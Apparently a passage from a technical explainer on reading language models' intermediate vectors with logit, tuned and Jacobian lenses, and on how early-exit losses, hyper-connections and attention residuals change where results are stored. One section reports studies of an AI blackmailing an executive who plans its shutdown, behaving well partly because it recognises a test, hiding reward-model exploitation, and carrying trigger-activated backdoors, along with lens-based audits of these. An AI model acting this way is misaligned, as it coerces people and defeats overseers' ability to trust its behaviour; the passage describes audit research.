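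They also found that in the first third of Sonnet, the tuned lens's matrix is practically the identity. All the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from its constant vector, which is the same for every text. This may not hold for other models, since the tuned lenses in Lombardo and colleagues' experiments matched the final top token after the first layer more often than a constant vector plausibly could.

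### Oranges in a sentence about a painting

Gurnee and colleagues number Sonnet's layers from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The top result was "orange" over a range of layers, and "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" at others. In the last few layers, it was "edly", the next token.

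When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens at "ook" showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and "seven" later still. The vectors at "ook" thus held two successive results of the calculation, even though neither number helps to copy a sentence about a painting and the calculation had no visible effect on the copied text.

The instruction to concentrate may have had less effect than it seems. In further tests, just mentioning a concept or a sum in the prompt put the target word at the top of the lens's list almost as often as an instruction to focus on it. Without any mention, the word almost never appeared. Telling the model not to think about a concept had about the same effect as mentioning it, while calling the concept irrelevant to the task made the word appear less often. The results are good evidence that the vectors hold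 such content, but weaker evidence that the model holds it deliberately.

Across many texts, the word lists differed between three ranges of layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, they were mostly uninterpretable. From layer 38 to about layer 92, they contained words for concepts that often appeared in neither the input nor the output, and the same word tended to stay at the top over several neighbouring positions. In later layers, the lists changed with every token and increasingly matched the model's next word. This late switch agrees with Lombardo and colleagues' results in other models.

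Most of these measurements use the lens itself, so the researchers looked for the lower boundary in another way. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector at that position shifted gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to what one country or the other would have produced and switched abruptly between them. This shows a change at that depth without relying on the lens. But the vector could still have held nameable content in earlier layers, before it settled on one country.

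### Swapping what the lens reads

A word list can include concepts that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the intermediate vectors. Each token's lens vector is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, and the token's score is essentially the dot product of that row with h_ℓ. To swap one concept for another, the researchers measured how much of each concept's lens vector the stream contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the stream unchanged.

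When researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, it said "Soccer". After they swapped the lens vectors for soccer and rugby, it said "Rugby". Swaps also changed answers that depended on an unstated step. Sonnet completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but with 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant". On 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer matching the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

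The vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers' lens vectors and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the answer. If it had worked only through a hidden "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

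Some other direction for soccer might work just as well as the lens vector, so these results don't show that lens vectors are special. To test this, the researchers first built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the stream just before Sonnet answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part is the best approximation of the vector that uses only 16 lens vectors, each in a positive amount. The split needs this limit because there are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors together can express any vector.

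The verbalizable part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. The researchers repeated the naming experiment with each part separately, then did the same for two-step questions. For these, they used an average vector for the intermediate concept and up to 25 lens vectors, which accounted for 10–15% of that vector's variance. The table shows how often each swap put the new answer in the top five for naming or in first place for two-step questions.

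| | Lens vectors alone | Verbalizable part | Remainder | Remainder, lens amounts held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the last column, the researchers swapped the remainder but kept the amounts of the concept's lens vectors at their original values throughout the later layers. The effect nearly vanished, so the remainder seems to act here by causing later layers to write the concept in verbalizable form.

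Part of the gap between 59% and 5% comes from how the test works. The lens vectors are by definition the directions with the largest average effect on what the model says, so one would expect them to be good at changing it. The two-step questions are a fairer test because the swapped concept is not the answer, and there the remainder did considerably better. The researchers also scaled all the edits in the naming experiment to the same length, but at its natural size the remainder is nearly four times as long as the verbalizable part. The comparison therefore shows that the verbalizable part has far more effect per unit of length, which does not establish that it accounts for most of the effect in an unedited run.

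Lens vectors can also affect distant tokens without affecting nearby ones. The researchers added the lens vector for "lightning" to the stream during the user's message, then asked Sonnet whether it had detected an implanted thought. Sonnet did not write the word until the point in its reply where it reported the thought. Attention heads presumably carried the concept forward. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, the share of injected concepts that Sonnet reported fell from 54% to 9%. On ordinary text, the same change altered the top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. Much of what these heads move between positions therefore seems to have little effect on the next token.

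Zahedi and colleagues obtained a similar result with an open model, Gemma-3-4B-it. They gave the model examples of countries with their capitals and edited one vector at a time. When they swapped one country for another at the country's own position, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs if the edit used Jacobian lens directions, but for only 2% if it used rows of the unembedding at the same layer. When they pushed the vector at the last position towards another capital, unembedding directions worked for 90% of items from layer 7 of 34, while Jacobian lens directions did so only from layer 28.

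For the same word, the two kinds of direction had an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. Zahedi and colleagues explain the results by how each direction is used. At the last position, a push along a token's row of the unembedding stays in the sum until the output step reads it. At the country's position, later layers must read the vector and compute something from it, and they mostly read directions other than the unembedding row. This is about the clearest demonstration so far that a word can have one direction as an input to later layers and another as an output.

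### Taking the verbalizable part away

If intermediate results pass mainly through lens vectors, removing those vectors should especially hurt performance on multi-step problems. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, across bands of layers of different widths. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens so that the edit would not simply delete the answer. With the widest band, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, its top prediction stayed the same at most positions.

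The effect varied across fourteen tasks. Sonnet's performance hardly fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, and copying an answer out of a passage. It fell well below that of the unaltered Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, analogies, deciphering a simple code, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, it fell much more when Sonnet had to answer at once than when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps hold some of what the stream would otherwise have to.

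The tasks don't fully fit the researchers' division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Those on which performance drops sharply include TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but the multiple-choice questions also test knowledge and are almost unaffected. The difference may depend partly on whether the model has to produce a word itself or choose among words already in the prompt.

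### What the other 90% holds

In layers 38 to 92, the verbalizable part of the stream never explained over 10% more of the stream's variance than the same number of random directions would. About 25 lens vectors were active at a time. Most of the stream therefore cannot be described briefly in single words, at least with this lens.

When Sonnet continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the line at about the right column, which requires some count of the characters, but no number appeared in the lens's lists. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, Sonnet answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. Sonnet can evidently use a character count to format text without putting it in the form that the lens reads.

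Content can also change in its verbalizable form without changing in its other form, and vice versa. When Sonnet was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose much higher in the lens's lists. A linear probe for Python code, with its verbalizable part removed, hardly responded, though it did respond to real Python. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

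For the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in order of depth, and swaps confirmed the sequence in Sonnet. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the verbalizable part and write only the result into it.

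A sparse autoencoder gives some idea of what else the intermediate vectors hold. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of its features pointed mainly along a few lens vectors. Many of the others recorded syntax and similar details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Each of these may be easy to describe, but the words the lens produced for them were unrelated to what they did.

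### Blind spots of the lens

Some of that 90% may be missing only because the lens has a small vocabulary. It has one vector per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried building vectors for longer words by averaging the stream at points where the word was about to come up. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these vectors changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the lens vectors for the names' first fragments could not do. But like the tuned lens, the new vectors sometimes skip ahead to the answer. A more elaborate method, which describes a vector in ten phrases of four tokens, accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5. That figure uses a rescaled measure, so it is not directly comparable with the 10%.

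Averaging causes a different kind of failure, because opposite effects can cancel. In the earlier example of a pet that barks or meows, barking makes "dog" more likely in a plain sentence and less likely in one with "not". If both kinds of sentence are equally common, the average effect is zero and the lens shows neither animal, although later layers use the information every time. Real texts are rarely so balanced, but Zahedi and colleagues found something similar in Gemma. Swaps of ordinary words in antonym and translation tasks failed almost completely, while copying the whole vector from a prompt with the new word worked in 80–88% of cases. The more dictionary senses a word had, the lower the lens tended to rank it at its own position. An average over many contexts keeps the effects a word always has, so it suits names like "France" better than a word like "flat", which has 24 senses.

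Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the lens finds nothing readable in Sonnet's early layers. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the average derivative is too crude so far from the output. In Gemma, the lens at layer 4 ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th at their own positions, just after the model had read them. The vector must still have held the word there, so in this case the lens missed it. A lens's failure to find a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent. The lens could also read the state at the city's position from about a fifth of Gemma's depth, earlier than in Sonnet, so Sonnet's boundary at 38% may not apply to other models.

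Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise two later studies that suggest what kind of content the lens tends to detect. Ostrow and colleagues found that it tends to pick out directions along which a small disturbance grows from layer to layer and has consistent effects across contexts. Yan and colleagues found that the effects it measures are concentrated on nearby tokens and a few positions. The lens would probably miss a weak signal that one head uses once, hundreds of tokens later.

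Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens is meant to reduce the noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts a layer's vectors into eight groups, averages the Jacobian separately in each, and combines the averages with weights that can be negative. It also changes how the derivatives pass through normalisations and MLPs, so that less noise builds up. The weights are trained on tasks with known intermediate steps so that the lens shows those steps. This brings back some of the tuned lens's difficulty, because the lens is now fitted to examples of what it is supposed to find.

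### Auditing what a model does not say

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that tests of behaviour alone can miss serious faults, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. A readout of intermediate vectors that needs little computation could help detect such faults. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of runs in which Sonnet called the situation a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Sonnet still declined to blackmail the executive in most runs,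 but its good behaviour in the original test partly depended on recognising the test.

The lens can also show traces of training. Researchers trained one model to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. At the start of the model's replies to ordinary questions, the lens regularly listed "reward" and "bias". The logit lens did not, and neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The investigators already knew which words to look for, so the result was easier to recognise than it would be in a real audit.

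Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this use on copies of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared each copy's weights with the original's, found the directions in which fine-tuning had most changed what the layers write to the residual stream, and decoded these into words. The plain Jacobian lens improved the typical rank of the backdoor's word within single layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely helped when they combined all layers, because it raised the same irrelevant words in many layers. With the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor was among the top ten in 11 settings. Control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed that some other apparent detections were false.

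Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of a model's computation. Zahedi and colleagues found that for 89–92% of retrieval questions and 39–63% of questions with several steps, the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in Gemma's residual stream before the model wrote any reasoning. For ordering puzzles, the correct answer emerged only as the model wrote its last steps. The model may not use an answer that appears early, however.

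Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the lens would be enough. They compare the verbalizable part to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but the line-break example matters more for practical auditing. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out the way it counts characters, without any of the relevant words appearing in the lens.

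## What happens when the training or the addition is changed

The argument about intermediate vectors assumes that the loss depends only on the final prediction and that each layer adds its contribution to a single running total. Developers have altered both design choices. If the argument is right, a loss that scores every layer's prediction should make the middle vectors look more like predictions, though it may make the final prediction worse. Combining the layers' contributions differently should change where a model can store intermediate results, and which vectors researchers need to examine with a lens to find them.

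### Scoring every layer's prediction

Developers mostly train models this way for early exit, which saves computation by stopping after a few layers when the next token is easy. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) gives the loss as a weighted sum,

loss = β_1 loss_1 + β_2 loss_2 + ... + β_L loss_L

where loss_i is the prediction error when the model stops after layer i, and the weights add up to one. Ordinary training is the case in which only β_L is above zero.

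Early exit predates large language models. Early versions attached output branches to some layers of an image classifier, and a later translation model had a separate unembedding for every decoder layer. *LayerSkip* (2024) combined early exit with layer dropout, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, and used one unembedding for all exits. With separate unembeddings, each layer can represent its prediction in different directions, because each unembedding is trained with that layer. A shared unembedding pushes all layers towards the same directions.

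*BitSkip* (2025) adopts the shared unembedding in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters. It weights the exits in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives the first layer 32% of the exit loss and the last layer less than 3%. During training it also skips later layers more often than early ones, except for the last, which always runs. Skipping probably discourages some intermediate results too, since a result written for layer 9 is of little use if layer 9 is often skipped.

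No training loss can make a layer output an answer that takes more layers to compute than the model has run so far. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, the text-to-text model T5-large summarized dialogues. When it stopped after only a few layers, its summaries had almost no overlap with the reference summaries, and the study did not allow exits at the first four layers.

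The clearest measurement of this tradeoff still comes from Oskin's small models. Heavier penalties brought the lens scores halfway through the models much closer to the final scores but made the models worse at predicting text.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train only a separate output step to read its intermediate vectors. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) did this with Mistral 7B. At block 15, about halfway through, the model's own output step agreed with the model's final top token at 5.5% of positions, while the trained one agreed at 30.2%. At block 27, closer to the end, the figures were 33.7% and 49.4%. The vectors were the same in both cases, so the gap shows how much more a trained output step can get from them, though it may be computing the prediction rather than finding it there. The study also tried to change the vectors by fine-tuning the model on its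 normal loss plus half the loss at an early exit. Agreement rose by only 0.2%, but the fine-tuning used just 32 samples, too few to tell us much about what a full training run would do.

*Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) classifies texts using a separate small two-layer network on each layer's output. One variant trains only these networks, and the other trains the whole model. Even training the whole model puts little pressure on the layers to share a basis, because each layer has its own nonlinear classifier.

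Ordinary training seems to have the opposite effect. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compared intermediate layers with the final one at successive checkpoints of Pythia's training. At first, similarity to the final layer rose roughly in a straight line with depth, but as training went on, the middle layers diverged from the output. In models trained further to become assistants, the intermediate logits came to resemble the final ones later in the network than in the base models. This suggests that the ordinary loss does not push every layer towards the prediction, because more training should then have made early exit easier.

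### Where the intermediate results would go

Adding a loss at every layer does not necessarily remove information that later layers use. Suppose that in the three-token example, the correct token is "dog" and training gives equal weight to the lens loss after layer 1 and the final loss. The average loss is 0.86 for Model A and 2.59 for Model B, although both end with the same prediction. The added loss penalises Model B for an intermediate result that the unembedding reads as "cat", but adds no penalty for the one Model A stores in a direction the unembedding does not read. A model that wrote the answer in layer 1 would have a lower average loss than both, 0.17, but this is possible only when one layer is enough to compute the answer.

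For two-step problems, this training should therefore move intermediate results from directions like Model B's to directions like Model A's, as far as there is room. Unread content also makes the early prediction less confident, which lowers the added loss when the prediction is wrong and raises the loss when it is right.

None of these early-exit studies measured whether the content disappears or moves, and the question appears to be open. Oskin's angles can't show which happens, because they are angles between token scores, and content in a direction the unembedding ignores doesn't change them, however large that content is. A direct test would train two models that differ only in the added loss, shuffle the dark parts of their middle vectors, and compare how much worse each model gets at copying and at two-step questions.

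### Clear units, unreadable vectors

A loss can also act on middle layers without scoring their predictions. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. The models are built from units whose values, between 0 and 1, indicate how strongly a feature is present. The MLPs combine two such values, A and B, into A × B ("both") and A × (1 − B) ("A without B"). A unit of the second kind could, for example, represent a barking pet in a sentence without "not".

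An extra loss of v(1 − v) for every value v pushes the values towards 0 or 1. Its average over many tokens is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the unit's mean value. A unit stuck at 0 or 1 therefore incurs no penalty, and many units did get stuck. Only 2% of the MLP values were both decisive and dependent on the text. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 when the MLPs did not have this loss (lower is better). Adding a penalty for low variance brought it down to 144. When Oskin also let each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary neuron, 78% of the MLP values became decisive and dependent on the text. The quality of the predictions was on a par with an ordinary model's, though each result comes from a single training run.

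The middle vectors stayed as hard to decode as in ordinary transformers. The logit lens decoded them with about 5–8% accuracy, compared with 30–36% for a tuned lens. The logit lens could decode what 38.7% of the MLP units wrote into a nameable category. Counting units that either lens could decode this way raised the share to 65.3%, no doubt partly because each unit then had two chances to qualify. One pattern, spread over 21 units, responded to clause and sentence boundaries but decoded to no token. It had a small but measurable effect on the model's loss.

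This result is expected, because Oskin's added losses restrict what a unit detects but leave its output weights free. Restricting a head's output worked badly in the companion paper, *Legible-by-Construction* (2026). Training collapsed when the head's values were limited to between 0 and 1 after the output matrix, although the same limit before that matrix was harmless. Oskin explains that if a head has to write in terms of the vocabulary, it can easily reduce the loss by writing how common each token is and ignoring the context.

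An editing experiment shows again that later layers and the output can use different directions for the same word. Oskin tried to make a model continue a text as if "France" had appeared earlier, and measured how far its predictions were from those it made when the word was there. The KL divergence was 0.77 without an edit. Editing with a direction taken from the difference between texts with and without the word lowered it to 0.45, while editing with the word's embedding raised it to between 13 and 30. The embedding edit was made at a late layer, which left little computation to respond to it, so depth may explain part of the difference.

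### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, a design by Zhu and colleagues, replace the single residual stream with n parallel ones. The plain rule and the new one, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives it, are

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

X_ℓ = B_ℓ X_(ℓ−1) + C_ℓ F_ℓ(A_ℓ X_(ℓ−1))

X_ℓ has n rows, and each row is a stream as wide as the original. The n weights in A_ℓ blend the streams into one input for the layer. The n weights in C_ℓ set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and the n-by-n matrix B_ℓ mixes the streams with one another. The model can compute all these weights from the current streams, so *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the design as a memory that each layer queries and writes to.

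B_ℓ replaces the identity path, which can cause problems in a deep network. For example, mixing that enlarges the streams by 10% at each layer would enlarge them about 300-fold over 60 layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), in which B_ℓ must be (nearly) doubly stochastic, with no negative entries and every row and column summing to one. According to *mHC*, the unconstrained version trains unstably because it loses the identity path. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, and such mixing preserves the average across the streams, as *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out.

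The constraint also preserves much of the original sum. Let s_ℓ be the total of all n streams. The columns of B_ℓ add up to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing the total, and

s_ℓ = s_(ℓ−1) + c_ℓ a_ℓ

where c_ℓ is the sum of the weights in C_ℓ and a_ℓ is the layer's output. If the output step simply adds the streams together, the final vector is a sum of contributions as before, each multiplied by a number. Direct logit attribution still works once one includes those numbers and holds them fixed.

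The layers, however, read A_ℓ X_(ℓ−1), which can differ greatly from the total. If there are two streams and a layer writes its output only to the first, a later layer that reads only the second receives none of it, even though the output step reads all of it. If B_ℓ then keeps three quarters of each stream in place and moves one quarter to the other, the streams hold shares of 0.75 and 0.25 after one step, and 0.625 and 0.375 after two. The total stays at 1, and the difference between the streams halves at every step.

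Such differences give the model more room for content that the output step doesn't read. With four streams of width d, the state has 4d dimensions, and for any fixed set of output weights, 3d of them have no effect on the final vector. They therefore have no effect on the logits, however large the singular values of W_U are, whereas the dark space of an ordinary transformer depends on some of those values being small. How freely a layer can write into this space depends on the weights in C_ℓ, since a contribution added to the streams with only positive weights also changes their total.

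Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with mHC and four streams to see how it uses them. In the middle layers, the streams split into two groups, with similar content within each group. The groups were fully distinct by layer 12 and gradually merged towards the end. The differences between streams may be useful to later layers but no longer needed near the output, or repeated mixing may simply average them out.

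Similar streams were not always interchangeable. The researchers set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the change in the prediction this repaired, with all mixing weights held at their original values. When streams 0 and 1 were set to zero, restoring stream 0 repaired 84% of the change on average, and restoring stream 1 repaired 59%. The two streams evidently hold overlapping information, though stream 0 matters more. These results come from a single, rather weak model that passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so larger models may use their streams differently.

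Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. For mHC, the natural counterpart of the logit lens is to combine the streams as the output step does and then unembed the result. With equal output weights, this gives exactly what the model would predict if later layers wrote nothing, because mixing does not change the sum of the streams. The combined reading would miss differences between the streams, so one should also read each stream separately, or the blend that the next layer receives. A Jacobian lens would need one matrix per stream.

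These models are already widely released. The DeepSeek-V4 series uses mHC, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with four such streams.

### Weighting earlier contributions

Moonshot, the company that makes the Kimi models, dropped the running total altogether. Write a_0 for the embedding h_0, and count each attention part and each MLP as a layer. In an ordinary transformer, layer ℓ reads

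a_0 + a_1 + ... + a_(ℓ−1)

With the attention residuals that the company's Kimi Team introduced in *Attention Residuals* (2026), it reads

α_(0→ℓ) a_0 + α_(1→ℓ) a_1 + ... + α_(ℓ−1→ℓ) a_(ℓ−1)

The weights are positive and add up to one. Each is proportional to exp(w_ℓ · RMSNorm(a_i)), where w_ℓ is a learned vector for layer ℓ. The output step also has its own weights. To save memory, a block version adds up the contributions within each group of layers as usual and applies the weights only to the group totals.

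With this design, a contribution no longer has to stay in every later vector. In the three-token example, Model B's first layer writes (4, 0, 0, 0), and its second layer has to cancel this before the output. If the output step instead gives weights of 0.1 to the embedding, 0.1 to layer 1 and 0.8 to layer 2, the second layer can write (0, 3, 0, 0). The final vector is then (0.5, 2.4, 0, 0), and "dog" gets a probability of 81% without any cancellation. An intermediate result can therefore lie in a direction to which the unembedding is sensitive and still have little direct effect on the output.

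Each weight applies to a whole contribution, so the output step can't drop part of a vector and keep the rest. When the Kimi Team gave different parts of the vector separate weights in the block version, the loss rose slightly, from 1.746 to 1.752.

The output still has a simple additive form. All its weights share one divisor, which the final normalisation removes, so in the full version

logits = W_U norm(e_0 a_0 + e_1 a_1 + ... + e_L a_L)

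where e_i = exp(w_out · RMSNorm(a_i)) and w_out is the learned vector for the output step. Each e_i depends only on its own contribution. A logit lens can stop this sum after layer ℓ and unembed the result. But no layer need receive that vector, because every layer weights the contributions in its own way. In an ordinary transformer, the lens and the next layer start from the same h_ℓ, and here one has to choose between decoding what the output step would read and decoding what a particular layer reads.

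The learned weights suggest which earlier contributions the layers use. In a model with 16 attention parts and 16 MLPs, each layer gave the most weight on average to the one just before it. The embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially for attention, and a few layers drew on much earlier layers. These weights don't measure effects directly, since a large weight on a short vector may have little effect.

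The plain sum reached a loss of 1.766, and full attention residuals reached 1.737. When each layer could read only the embedding and the last eight contributions, the loss was 1.764, so access to distant contributions accounts for nearly all of the gain. This restricted version still matched the plain sum, even though its layers had to rewrite any information needed more than eight layers later, which suggests that a model can do without permanent storage. Using the same weights for every text gave a loss of 1.749, so the usefulness of each contribution seems to depend partly on the text.

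The Kimi Team also trained two models with 48 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with the plain sum and one with the block version. The block version did better on most benchmarks and worse on none. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 44.4, compared with 36.9 for the plain sum. On MMLU, which tests knowledge more broadly, it scored 74.6, compared with 73.5. The team suggests that scores improve most on problems with several steps because later layers can retrieve earlier results. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on benchmark scores from one pair of models, and nobody traced intermediate results.

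Kimi (2026) confirms that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses attention residuals. *Attention Residuals* presents them as the only change to the earlier Kimi Linear architecture, and the released Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition, according to Raschka's *attention residuals*. Raschka's notes on K3, however, describe them as already part of Kimi Linear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the block version, with eight layers per block (four attention and four MLP). Contributions within a block are still added with equal weight. For the output step to use one without interference from another, the other must still lie in a direction that the output step reads weakly, or a later contribution must cancel it.
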